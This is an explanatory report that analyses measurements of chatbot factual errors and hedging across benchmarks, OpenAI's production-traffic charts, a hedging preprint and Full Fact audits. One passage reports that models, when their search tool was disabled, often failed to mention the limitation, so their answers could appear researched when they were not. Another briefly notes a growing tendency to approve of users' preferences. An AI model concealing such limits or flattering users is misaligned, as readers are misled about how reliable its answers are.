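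Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, which is a share of the replies that were not fully correct and not of all questions. The main score of 54 makes it possible to work out the error rate. If *w* is the share of questions answered wrongly, the share answered correctly is 0.54 + *w*, which leaves 0.46 − *w* not fully correct. Therefore:

*w* = 0.11 × (0.46 − *w*), so *w* = 0.0506 ÷ 1.11 = 0.046

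Carbon got about 5% of all questions wrong. For Fable 5.1 the calculation runs the other way, from its accuracy of 68% and its score of 46:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 7% | about 24% |
| Hallucination rate as the firm defines it | 11% | about 69% |

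Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Fable got about 9 more questions in 100 right than Carbon, but about 17 more wrong. With one point for each right answer, Fable would outscore Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

Press accounts have mixed up these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) credited Carbon with the lowest hallucination score, but Carbon led on the main score, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The article also cited a score of 54 out of 100 as evidence that even the best models are far from reliable. Most of Carbon's missing points come from questions it didn't fully answer, and relatively few from false statements.

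*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave Carbon a much lower rate than the 11% reported two weeks earlier. The article cites an update of 7 November, so Voss may have used newer data. But 4.2% is also close to Argon's rate and to the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, so a mix-up is possible.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate on the list in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters. A model that small can't have stored many expert-level facts, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

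### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

Expert questions don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but OpenAI has come closer by checking replies to real ChatGPT conversations. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, compares four models that could search the web. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate.

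| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Right claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Although o3 reasons before it answers, it was no more accurate than GPT-4o here, so reasoning doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking cut the share of wrong claims by about two-thirds while making nearly as many correct ones. Some of gpt-5-main's improvement came from shorter answers, since it also made fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

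OpenAI's later figures can't extend this table. In December 2025 it published new results with GPT-5.2, which Aigazine summarized:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two tables, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The most likely reason is that the tables used different conversations or grading. In the December table, GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Aigazine reported that errors fell by "roughly 30 to 40 percent", which matches the 34% drop in responses with a major error since GPT-5.1 but not the 21% drop since GPT-5.

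By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting results on a harder test set, made up of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how many new responses contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in everyday use.

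The choice of conversations may also make new models look more accurate than they are. A chat model's answers vary from one try to the next, so even an unchanged model would probably avoid some of the flagged errors on a second attempt. If some of the errors came from Sol itself, the set would be biased against Sol.

OpenAI's internal figures for GPT-6.1 Terra call for similar caution. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% and concludes that the model still fails in about one response in six. If OpenAI tested Terra on the same kind of flagged conversations, ordinary users would see errors much less often.

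According to Tom's Hardware, Google said that Carbon reduced unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon did. Without a starting rate, we can't calculate what share of Carbon's claims are unsupported or what share of its answers contain such claims.

### What web search changes

Web search can give a model facts it never learned, such as an obscure birthday, so it should reduce errors about such facts. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of a Google paper, says that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools helped. Blake cites a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which web retrieval and extended reasoning together lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%. That result doesn't separate the effect of search from that of reasoning.

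Models that can use search still make factual errors. All four models in OpenAI's August 2025 chart could use it, and GPT-4o got about one claim in eight wrong. In the same chart, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong in ordinary conversations, while GPT-5 without search got about 49% of the difficult questions in AA-Omniscience wrong. The two tests differ in difficulty and in what they count, so the gap between these rates can't be used to measure the benefit of search.

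Search also creates a new way to mislead readers, because an answer can look as if the model had looked it up when it hadn't. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that would normally need a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting how often the final message didn't mention the limitation. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that discourage such behavior in its products, so the results compare the two models but don't show how often users encounter the problem.

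### Most wrong answers had no hedge

None of the results so far include a count of hedges. The best recent evidence on wording comes from a November 2026 preprint by Sadi and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia.

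The team asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the main person or thing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the missing detail rather than a harder topic.

| | Complete question | Key detail missing |
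|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Attempted answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest of the time, and most of those answers were wrong. A model that replies to "Of which tribe was this chief?" with the name of a tribe must assume a particular chief. The models stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%). Their wrong answers to incomplete questions were hedged slightly more often than their other wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

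Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Only 2.1% were emphatic, and 73.2% were in the middle category of plain statements and weak markers. The difference between plain and emphatic answers probably matters little to readers, since the people who judged Marvin's opening words treated plain and emphatic ones almost alike.

The models did hedge more when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers compared with 11.1% of right ones. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

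| | Hedge | No hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 579 | 651 |
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 |

Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged answers, so the lack of a hedge was a poor reason to trust an answer.

Sadi and colleagues summarize how well the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 of pure chance. To see why it is so low, imagine picking one wrong answer and one right answer at random and trying to identify the wrong one from its hedges alone:

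| What the pair looks like | Share of pairs | Chance of picking the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer has a hedge | 22% | 100% |
| Only the right answer has a hedge | 8% | 0% |
| Both have a hedge, or neither does | 70% | 50% |

This gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The published value is slightly lower because it also separates emphatic answers from plain ones. In most pairs, the wording doesn't help. Numerical confidence scores usually do considerably better, so models may have better information internally than their wording conveys. Sadi and colleagues couldn't check this in their five models because the service they used returned no probabilities.

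The models also differed in how often they hedged:

| Model | Attempted answers that were wrong, complete questions | Wrong answers with no hedge, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 34.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 82.5% |

Google's Gemma 4 was only slightly more accurate than its Gemma 3 on complete questions, but hedged about twice as large a share of its errors. Qwen3-Next had the lowest error rate on complete questions but hedged fewer of its errors than Gemma 4 did.

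The same models included a safety caveat in 91% of their answers to questions such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, so the lack of hedges was not part of a general tendency to leave out warnings. Developers have evidently trained models to warn about dangerous chemicals much more consistently than about doubtful facts.

### How far the 75% can be trusted

The study's largest gap is its lack of proprietary models, so it can't show how often the latest versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini hedge their errors. Sadi and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and asked for concise answers. More reasoning might have led to more refusals, and asking for concise answers may discourage hedges. All the questions were in English.

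The error rates depend on the questions chosen. Many came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to have tempting wrong answers. Fourteen others referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the complete versions were unanswerable. Excluding those 14 lowers the share of attempted answers that were wrong to 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% for incomplete ones, so questions missing a detail still had the higher error rate.

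After scoring, the team relabeled 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of which were to incomplete questions. An AI assistant helped with the review, and the team published every changed label with its original. The correction probably made the figures on hedging more accurate, because counting a doubtful reply such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as a wrong answer would have overstated how much the models hedged their errors.

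The wording was also difficult to judge, and the two raters reached only moderate agreement on their first attempt (kappa 0.50). After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 replies compared. This shows that they had settled on the same rule, but another team might use a different one. Since the middle category includes "likely", a broader definition of a hedge would lower the 75.3% somewhat.

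### Full Fact's audits

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested leading chatbots on questions that matter to the public for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series. Its staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks, then labeled the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Those questions covered simple facts and disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The labeling criteria included consistency over time and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

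Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or failed to account for changes in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer, as if it applied everywhere, to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Adding "I think" to such an answer would hardly help, because the reader still wouldn't know where the rule applies.

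There were also a few clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. Repeating a test daily reveals errors that a single test could miss, but an ordinary user usually sees one answer on one day. If that answer has no hedge, the user can't tell from it that the model might reply differently tomorrow.

Chatbots did worse in an earlier analysis, in which Full Fact asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that multiple models repeated misinformation on these topics, both before and after the charity had published its own articles about them. The two audits used different questions, so the better result in the later one doesn't show that chatbots improved in between.

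### Comparisons with 2023

Invented references seem to have declined the most. A team took 50 published observations about chat models and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in an analysis *Nature* reported in November 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the newer models rarely or never cited academic sources that don't exist. In 2023, more than half of GPT-3.5's references were invented. The improvement fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that the statistics of training don't force models to make up titles. However, the team published its analysis as a blog post, without peer review.

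Nearly half of the 50 traits had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after researchers described them. A few had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of users' preferences.

Even if models invent fewer references per answer, the total number in circulation can still rise. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Voss reports a similar trend in law. By June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. These totals depend on how many people use the tools, how many check the results and how hard others look for fakes, so they don't measure any model's error rate.

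The best comparison of error rates on short factual questions comes from SimpleQA, where GPT-4o got 61% of questions wrong in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% wrong in February 2026. The drop somewhat overstates general progress because OpenAI selected the questions using its own models' errors.

None of these tests directly follows up the other main results of 2023. That year, Min and colleagues found no support in Wikipedia for 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. In 2025, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, but its test used real conversations, allowed web search and didn't rely on Wikipedia alone. Error rates have very likely fallen, but because the tests differ, the ratio of these two figures doesn't show by how much.

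Changes in wording are even harder to trace. Zhou and colleagues found phrases about certainty in 5% of chat models' answers to ordinary prompts. In a later test by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted. But the two studies tested different models, and the earlier one used multiple-choice questions and counted emphatic phrases as well as hedges. In the later one, 40% of the answers were to questions with a detail missing. The higher figure may therefore reflect the questions more than any change in how models express doubt.
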